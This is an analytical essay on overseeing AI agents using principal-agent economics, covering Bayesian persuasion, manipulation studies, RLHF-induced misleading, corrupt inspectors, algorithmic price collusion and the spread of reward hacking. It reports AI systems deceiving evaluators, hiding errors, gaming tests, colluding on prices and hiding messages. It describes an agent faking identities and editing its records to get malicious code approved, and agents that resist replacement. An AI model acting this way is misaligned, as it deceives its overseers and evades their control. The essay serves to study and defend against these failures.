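The judge would do best to choose the investigation herself. If the prosecutor still chooses it, she can demand stronger proof. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, he could win convictions in only a third of cases, and she would wrongly convict about 3 defendants in 100 instead of 30. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could commit to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, he would have to reveal everything. She may find that commitment hard to keep when a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty, and she would have to acquit everyone if no investigation could remove all doubt.

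She could also seek a second source. Because the prosecutor leaves her exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting, even weak extra evidence would help. If she ordered an independent test that is right 70% of the time for the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result, and followed it, she would be right in 82 cases out of 100.

If the prosecutor knows about the second test, his best plan is to change his investigation so that the evidence is strong enough for her to convict whatever the test shows. That requires a 70% probability of guilt, which he can reach in about 43% of cases. Out of every 100 defendants, about 13 innocent people would be convicted instead of 30. The second test would never change a verdict, but he would have to supply better evidence because of it.

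A coding agent could be in the prosecutor's position if its training rewarded it for getting changes accepted and it chose which tests to run. Suppose a programmer believes that 60% of the agent's changes are sound, and accepts a change when she is at least 90% sure it is sound. However the agent chose its tests, it could get at most 67% of its changes accepted. This limit assumes that she knows how the agent chooses its tests. If she took them for a neutral sample, she could be much too confident in the results.

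### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons the person can weigh, while manipulation gets around their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

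The prosecutor is a borderline case of manipulation. He misrepresents nothing, and the judge knows how he chose the investigation, but he benefits from making sure that nobody would collect certain facts. The case would be much clearer if he also hid how he had designed the investigation.

The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues also count the attempt itself as a harm, partly because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release but not its later effects on users.

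An AI system can have two advantages over the person it is trying to influence. It may have information about the person, such as their age or politics, that helps it choose an argument. Or it may have information about the subject that the person can't check.

### What the AI knows about the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested whether personal data makes a debater more persuasive. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. In the debates where GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the information, it did not clearly outperform people.

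This suggests that the information helped, but the result is imprecise. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. This figure does not measure how much the data added, because the comparison was with people rather than with GPT-4 without the data.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation had only a small effect. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

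The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because personalisation can mean different things. Akbulut and colleagues also cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. A model might make better use of a personality profile than of a short list of demographic facts. Still, Hackenburg's experiments are the better guide to ordinary political conversations, because they were much larger and covered many issues.

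They also suggest that the second advantage may matter more. Someone who reads two dozen statistics in a ten-minute conversation can't check them all. They may reasonably take the large number of facts as a sign that the case is strong, and so reach a bad conclusion if some of the facts are wrong.

### A test of manipulation in 2026

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it, including by committing money.

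In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The cards used for comparison also favoured one side, so the experiment did not compare the model with balanced information.

The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between subjects and between countries, so a developer can't assume that a model found harmless in one setting will be harmless in another. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds.

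This last result is a problem for detecting manipulation by searching transcripts for flattery or false urgency. A conversation may contain many crude tricks and persuade nobody, or persuade through a selective list of facts without using any. The measure of success counts every change of belief, so it also includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. Because the model had a hidden goal in both versions, the study shows what it can do under instruction, but not how often it would try to manipulate someone without being told to persuade them.

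### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. They usually first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then train the language model to score well with it. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, training can reward the language model for answers that look right even when they are wrong.

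Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. Training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The evaluators also caught fewer of the errors:

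| Task | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general reward model | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% |

Evaluators did not seem to try less hard after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each program, to imitate how people tended to check. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. On the question task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing.

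In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems. In the question task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

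Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problems had also been cut short.

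The evaluators in the original experiment did miss more errors, so it still shows that training can make wrong answers harder to catch, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback. Their corrected experiment suggests a practical remedy, which is to ensure that the grader, human or automated, can see the evidence needed to judge the answers.

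### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when evaluators lack that evidence. In its main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages in the log.

Suppose the user's payoff is −5 for a visible failure and −7 for a hidden one, which takes longer to find. If the installation is missing from the log, the evaluator thinks that either it failed and the agent hid the error, with probability h, or the agent never tried, which has a payoff of 0. The evaluator then rates a log with no installation at −7h and a visible failure at −5. Hiding the error gets the better rating, so training would favour it, unless h is above 5/7, or about 71%.

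Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent's work looks better than it is. Training reinforces whatever earns good ratings, so the agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. It also isn't trying to help, unlike the assistant in the previous section, which hid incompatible software versions from a user.

If evaluators are instead suspicious, and assume that the agent did nothing when its log shows nothing, the agent does best by filling the log with details of its successes, even if the user would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

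They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to such an evaluator isn't actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the agent can affect what the evaluator sees only through its actions, and that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's general habits. An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures could allow for it, as the judge allows for the prosecutor's choice of investigation.

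A developer could try to correct the ratings by modelling what evaluators can see and what they assume about the rest. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while ordinary training did so in none. In some situations, though, no number of ratings is enough to work out what the evaluator wants, and the evaluator needs to see more.

### Misleading an operator

Most of the large experiments concern political opinions, and it is unclear how far their results apply to operators. Compared with a voter discussing tax policy, an operator usually has the advantages of some expertise, access to records and a decision that can turn out to be wrong. But the operator may also have hundreds of decisions to make and only seconds for each. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale is weak evidence about whether such a person would approve a harmful command.

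Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses the operator's position as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to another who may know more or want something different. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that an agent's flattery, manipulation or deception can leave the person in charge unable to monitor it reliably. Under US law, the supervising person or company could still be liable for negligent supervision if they had not taken reasonable care.

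In at least one recorded case, a current model tried to mislead someone whose approval it needed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. With the developers' cybersecurity safeguards switched off, agents went beyond what the testers had allowed in 10 of 122 runs, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, but one refusal doesn't show how often people would resist such attempts.

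A direct experiment could give operators the same mix of sound and harmful proposals from two agents, one with a hidden reason to get the harmful ones approved. It could vary whether that agent had personal information about the operator and whether the operator could consult records the agent had not selected, then compare hit rates and false-alarm rates. The political experiments weakly suggest that access to records might make the larger difference. If it did, a company would do better to spend money on independent records than on hiding its operators' personal details from the agent.

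### Asymmetric understanding

Independent records help only if the operator can understand them. Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, thinks AI may create a deeper problem than unequal information. A car seller who knows about a faulty gearbox has more information than the buyer, but could explain the fault in words the buyer understands. Brunnermeier calls the deeper problem asymmetric understanding, in which one party can anticipate how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first party is systematically wrong.

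His example is the March 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but it contributed to the program's victory. The asymmetry disappeared once experts had worked out the logic of the move, so it need not be permanent, but the explanation came too late to help Lee in that game.

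A system can be poorly understood without creating this problem. People used aspirin for seven decades before scientists explained how it works, and the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. Trials were enough because aspirin has stable effects and does not adapt to the people testing it, but some AI models have changed their behaviour when they detected signs of a test. An erratic machine doesn't create asymmetric understanding either, because it can't predict people any better than they can predict it.

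Brunnermeier applies the idea to central banks. AI trading systems can learn from decades of a bank's speeches, minutes and decisions, while the bank may be unable to work out why they trade as they do. Traders could then arrange their positions so that the bank had to rescue them, and the bank might realise this only afterwards. Requiring a human to authorise large trades would make someone legally responsible again, but it wouldn't restore control if that person couldn't understand the trades either.

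Brunnermeier recommends simple, strict rules, because a finely adjusted rule gives a cleverer opponent more places to look for a gap. For a coding agent, an equivalent rule might forbid deleting any backup, even one the agent judges redundant. This would sometimes waste storage, and he acknowledges that blunt rules penalise good and bad behaviour alike.

He also recommends that central banks be less open about how they will act. Because AI systems could infer an unannounced rule from a bank's past decisions, he favours randomness within limits that the bank announces. An organisation could similarly audit a random 5% of an agent's actions. The agent could not learn which actions were safe from inspection, and the auditor would have a 64% chance of checking at least one of 20 separate violations. Secret incentives for inspectors rely on similar uncertainty.

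Brunnermeier presents all this as a speculative bad scenario and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He says less about a drawback of his remedies, which is that honest people also rely on predictable rules. Uncertainty meant for a trading algorithm may also hurt a borrower or a small bank.

His case for secrecy concerns what an institution reveals to the AI systems it deals with, and it gives no reason to keep operators uninformed. When Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, it deprived pilots of information without protecting them from anyone. In practice, it may be difficult to inform staff without also informing the agent. If an agent can search a company's internal documents, the company has to keep its audit plans somewhere else.

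## Corrupt inspectors and how secrecy affects collusion

An organisation can also use secrecy to stop the people it relies on from making deals with each other. Suppose an environmental agency sends an inspector to a factory. The inspector can see whether the factory dumps its waste, but the agency can't, so the factory may bribe the inspector to report no dumping. Economists call the agency the principal, the factory the agent and the inspector the monitor.

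Jean Tirole introduced this three-party model in 1986. According to *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020), he showed that a monitor is worth having even when bribery is possible, although bribery adds costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1997 that collusion is harder when the colluding parties hide information from each other.

A bribe is a trade, and private information can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. If the inspector's silence is worth 60 to the factory and the inspector would accept 50, they could agree on 55. But a factory that doesn't know the inspector's price might offer 10, and the inspector would refuse and report the factory.

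### The price of an honest inspector

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, asked whether a principal could create this uncertainty on purpose. Suppose the factory gains 60 by dumping and loses 100 if the inspector reports it. An inspector who takes a bribe destroys the evidence, so the agency can no longer punish the factory. But half the time the agency discovers that the report was false and fires the inspector, who loses the wage. In the simplest version, the inspector has no scruples and the factory makes a single offer.

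An inspector paid a wage of w loses 0.5w on average by lying, and so accepts any larger bribe. A factory that knows the wage offers slightly more than 0.5w and keeps the rest of the 60 it gains from dumping. Dumping stops being profitable only when 0.5w reaches 60, so the wage has to be 120. If bribery were impossible, the inspector would have no reason to lie, and even a wage of zero would be enough.

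Now suppose the agency draws the wage at random and tells only the inspector. The wage has a 40% chance of being 0 and a 60% chance of being 120. A tiny bribe works on the 40% of inspectors who are paid 0, which leaves the factory with 60. The others report the factory, which leaves it with 60 − 100 = −40. Its average gain is 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0. A bribe of just over 60 would work on every inspector but use up the factory's whole profit, and anything in between costs more than the tiny bribe without persuading more inspectors. The factory therefore gains nothing by dumping, and the average wage is only 72.

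The agency can save more by using many different wages. If a share F of inspectors would accept a bribe of b, the factory's average gain from dumping is

F × (60 − b) − (1 − F) × 40,

which is zero or less as long as F is no more than 40 / (100 − b). The cheapest scheme goes exactly to this limit for every possible bribe:

| Bribe | Share of inspectors who may accept it | Highest wage among them |
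|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 40 | 67% | 80 |
| 50 | 80% | 100 |
| 60 | 100% | 120 |

Because b = 0.5w, the share of inspectors who earn w or less is 40 / (100 − 0.5w). Integrating one minus this share from w = 0 to w = 120 gives an average wage of 120 − 80 × ln 2.5, or about 46.7, which matches Ortner and Chassang's general formula. If the agency openly paid every inspector 47, the factory could pay an inspector about 24 to stay silent and keep 36.

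The saving depends on how much the factory loses if an inspector refuses its bribe. With a punishment of 200, the average wage would fall to about 20. With a punishment of 65, barely more than the gain from dumping, it would be about 94, because the factory would risk little by making low offers.

Using a few inspectors who are hard to corrupt, and keeping their identities secret, works in a similar way. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who has heard of such an operation can't tell whether a small bribe will buy approval or lead to arrest.

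Inspectors may see random pay as unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest instead varying how closely the principal checks their reports. How tempting a bribe is depends on the inspector's wage multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If every inspector earned 120 and everyone knew the chance of getting caught, it would have to be 50% to deter bribery. If the chances were secret and varied between zero and 50%, an average of about 19% would be enough.

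### When more secrecy backfires

Real inspectors also differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and the factory may not know this either. If so, adding a secret wage can make dumping more attractive.

Suppose the share of inspectors whose dislike of lying is worth less than x is (x/100)². Then 4% have scruples worth less than 20, and 36% have scruples worth more than 80. The punishment is still 100, but the factory now gains 92 by dumping. If every inspector earns 40, one who takes a bribe loses 20 on average, so only the 25% whose scruples are worth less than 50 would accept a bribe of 70. The factory's average gain is 0.25 × 22 − 0.75 × 8 = −0.5, and no other bribe would make dumping profitable.

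The agency then keeps the same budget but secretly pays half the inspectors nothing and the other half 80. Now 49% of the first group and 9% of the second would accept a bribe of 70, or 29% overall. The factory's average gain rises to 0.29 × 22 − 0.71 × 8, or about 0.7, so it dumps. This happens because the low wage made many inspectors willing to accept the bribe, and the high wage deterred few who would otherwise have accepted.

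Ortner and Chassang prove that random wages always do worse than a fixed wage when more scrupulous inspectors are more common than less scrupulous ones. If more scrupulous inspectors are rarer, some randomness in wages helps. It also helps whenever the factory's best bribe under a fixed wage is no more than half the punishment.

An agency rarely knows how scrupulous its inspectors are, and it can't tell from total reports of dumping, since a fall could mean less dumping or more bribery. But if inspectors already have different secret wages, factories must treat them all alike, so the agency can compare reports across wage levels. In the example, inspectors paid 40 would refuse a bribe of 70 and report the factory 75% of the time, while those paid 0 and 80 would average 71%. The agency should therefore move towards equal wages. This method is reliable only for small changes in wages, because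 factories will adjust their bribes in response to a large change.

### A scheme that costs nothing on average

Von Negenborn and Pollrich reach a stronger result by letting the principal set payments to both sides. They prove that the principal can achieve anything it could achieve if the monitor's information were public, while paying the monitor nothing on average.

In a version of their example, a manager and an auditor both know a fact that the company doesn't. If both report it falsely, the manager gains 10. If their reports differ, both pay a large penalty. The company tosses a coin, shows it only to the auditor, and adjusts their pay according to the coin and the report. These are the results, including the manager's gain of 10 from a false report:

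| Coin | Both tell the truth | Both lie |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Manager +11, auditor −5.5 | Manager −1, auditor +5.5 |
| Tails | Manager −11, auditor +5.5 | Manager +21, auditor −5.5 |

On tails, lying costs the auditor 11, so she wants a bribe of more than 11. On heads, she gains 11 by lying and would do it without a bribe, but the manager would lose 12. A bribe of more than 11 persuades her either way, but lying gains the manager only (−12 + 32) / 2 = 10 on average, which is less than the bribe. A smaller bribe works only on heads, when her lie would lose him money. They therefore tell the truth, and the extra payments average zero for both. Used-car buyers face a similar problem, because the sellers most eager to accept a low price have bad cars.

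Unlike the random wage, this scheme doesn't depend on what the two sides already hide from each other. But it works only if the manager can bear large losses and the side deal can't depend on what each side is eventually paid. If they could settle up after being paid, they could agree to lie on tails and tell the truth on heads. Von Negenborn and Pollrich show only that honest reporting is one stable outcome, and don't rule out others in which the pair colludes.

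### What replaces the bribe

In the AI version of this problem, the company that deploys the system is the principal, an AI system does the work, and a human reviewer or another AI monitors it. Reviewers often have a reason to approve bad work even if nobody bribes them. A caseworker with a daily target gains from approving a bad decision quickly, and so does a programmer who wants a coding agent to finish.

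Secret incentives can't prevent this, because the random wage deters the factory only by making it guess how much to offer, and here there is no deal to disrupt. Suppose a reviewer saves effort worth 10 by approving a bad output, and the company catches half of these approvals. To be deterred, every reviewer must then stand to lose at least 20 if caught. If the company secretly gave 40% of reviewers nothing to lose, as in the two-wage scheme, those reviewers would have no reason to stop.

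The company could instead leave the decision to someone who gains nothing from approval, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, or reward reviewers for catching planted errors without rejecting correct work. Planted errors rely on a different kind of secrecy, which withholds information from the reviewer rather than from the party under review.

The original model fits better when someone outside the review team can bribe a reviewer. A contractor that sells software for benefit decisions to a city might offer a job to the official who checks those decisions. The city could rotate its reviewers and keep secret which of them it watches most closely. An AI agent with access to money could also offer a bribe, but this risk is speculative.

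When one AI checks another, it is less clear what would count as a wage. The nearest equivalent is whatever the checker's training has led it to pursue. If developers rewarded it for completed tasks, it is in the same position as the caseworker with a target. Two systems that take turns reviewing each other could trade approvals. If both had the same goal and it conflicted with the company's, each could approve the other's work without needing anything in return. This case is the most worrying for automated checkers that share a developer with the agents they check, because secrecy between the two would not prevent the collusion.

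Kolt used principal-agent analysis to study people and their AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to teams in which one AI supervises others. The paper cites tests in which models pursued their own goals, often when facing replacement, as evidence that goals can conflict in such teams.

### Can a reviewer's instructions stay private?

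The random wage works only if inspectors can't prove what they earn. The factory can't rely on an inspector's claim to be well paid, because a badly paid inspector would say the same to get a larger bribe. A payslip would prove the wage, but an inspector would find it hard to prove how closely the agency is watching. This is another reason to vary scrutiny instead of pay.

An AI checker's instructions are usually text, so the checker might repeat them to the agent, or the agent might find them in a file it can search. An agent that runs on the same model as the checker may be able to guess how the checker will respond without seeing its instructions. A more capable agent might predict the checker better than the company can, a form of what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding.

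The agent may also be able to learn by trial and error. The factory can make only one offer and risks punishment for it, but a coding agent usually tries another approach after a refusal. The agent's situation resembles the case where the punishment is barely larger than the gain, and secrecy saves little. To make secrecy more useful, the company would have to penalize refused attempts, perhaps by stopping the task and calling a person, but this would also punish honest mistakes.

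A more basic difference is that the inspector in Ortner and Chassang's model always sees the misconduct and only has to decide whether to report it, while human reviewers of AI often don't notice errors at all. An inspector who knows that nobody will check the report may stay honest in the model, but a real inspector may stop looking for misconduct.

### Algorithms that keep prices high

The best-studied form of collusion between AI systems is among sellers rather than inspectors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. They learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while,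 and then both gradually returned to the high price.

These punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. A badly designed program might charge too much because it hasn't learned that a lower price would earn more. But Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which made the danger of collusion seem remote.

Language models removed that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds. Small changes to the instructions affected how high prices rose. When the researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices, so the reasoning affected its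 behaviour. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

Sellers who collude silently need to see whether the other side is keeping to the arrangement. In Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices fell when sellers had unequal information or differed in other ways:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
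| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when the rival has undercut it, so it can't threaten to respond. Using models of different sizes did not help prevent collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. This is a reason to doubt that a smaller version of an agent would be a very independent checker of its work, although setting prices is very different from checking work.

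Mixing different kinds of agents does not reliably prevent collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depended on how a seller had set up its model. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of past results and only occasionally updated a range of prices moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. But in some mixtures of the two, one agent set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it, which kept both sellers' prices above cost.

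Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Customers pay too much whether or not sellers have an agreement, but regulators can prosecute an agreement. Without one, they may have to change what sellers can see.

Language models can also collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes simulated auctions in which models used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices without being told to. Anyone reading the chat could have caught them, but language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

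Reading a model's reasoning would not always reveal silent coordination. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models and found that faithful reasoning and competitive pricing were not associated. The most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its intention to cooperate but not about how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decision process also priced above the competitive level. An overseer should therefore compare prices with a competitive benchmark.

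### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without colluding. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

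Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer, the same model as the workers, judge 172 cheats, and it approved only one. This is mildly reassuring about using a model to check its own copies, although the cheats were visible in the code and the reviewer had no incentive to approve them. Of the workers who then saw a cheat in the record, 34% still copied it, even though the cheat they copied was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer.

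On one problem, in networks of 256 agents where the work had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends a great deal on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often one would appear in ordinary use.

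The agents were imitating each other, not colluding. They made no promises to each other, and the first agent to cheat had nothing to gain from the second doing so, so making them less certain of each other's incentives would not help. They may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. The labels mattered, which supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

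Knowing the reviewer's standards also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who weren't told this and had an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests are probably a more practical secret for a company to keep than its checker's incentives, because a cheat written for the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones.

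Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

### Borrowing from human anti-collusion measures

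Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, survey how people fight collusion and suggest equivalents for AI:

| Human measure | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Reduce an agent's reward, or remove its tools or access | A developer can relaunch a banned agent with slight changes |
| Leniency for informers | Spare the first agent that reports a joint scheme | Agents may file false reports, or collude without recognising it |
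| Monitoring and audits | Log messages and actions, and inspect some at random | Similar models may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Limit what agents see of each other, and mix different models | Legitimate cooperation may suffer too |
| Governance | Separate builders from checkers, and rotate both | People can't review millions of interactions |

Most of these measures are proposals, and the few tests used simple simulations. In one, researchers penalised Q-learning sellers whose prices rose above the market average, and collusion nearly disappeared when the penalty was large. A penalty is harder to design when nobody knows what honest behaviour would look like.

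Offering leniency to the first member to confess has a good record against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Leniency also makes partners uncertain of each other, because each has to fear that another will confess first. But an AI agent can respond to such an offer only if the penalty affects its decisions and it can tell that it is colluding. Two sellers may drift into high prices without making any agreement that they could confess to.

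Idowu and colleagues also point out that openness can reduce corruption but help sellers collude by letting them watch each other's prices. Sealed bids avoid this problem, because a cartel member can undercut the others before they notice. In a container shipping case, the European Commission had companies stop publishing their intended price rises.

A company that runs many AI agents can give overseers the full logs while showing each agent only what it needs from the others. That might include keeping rejected attempts to cheat out of the shared record, which Vaid suggests but did not test.
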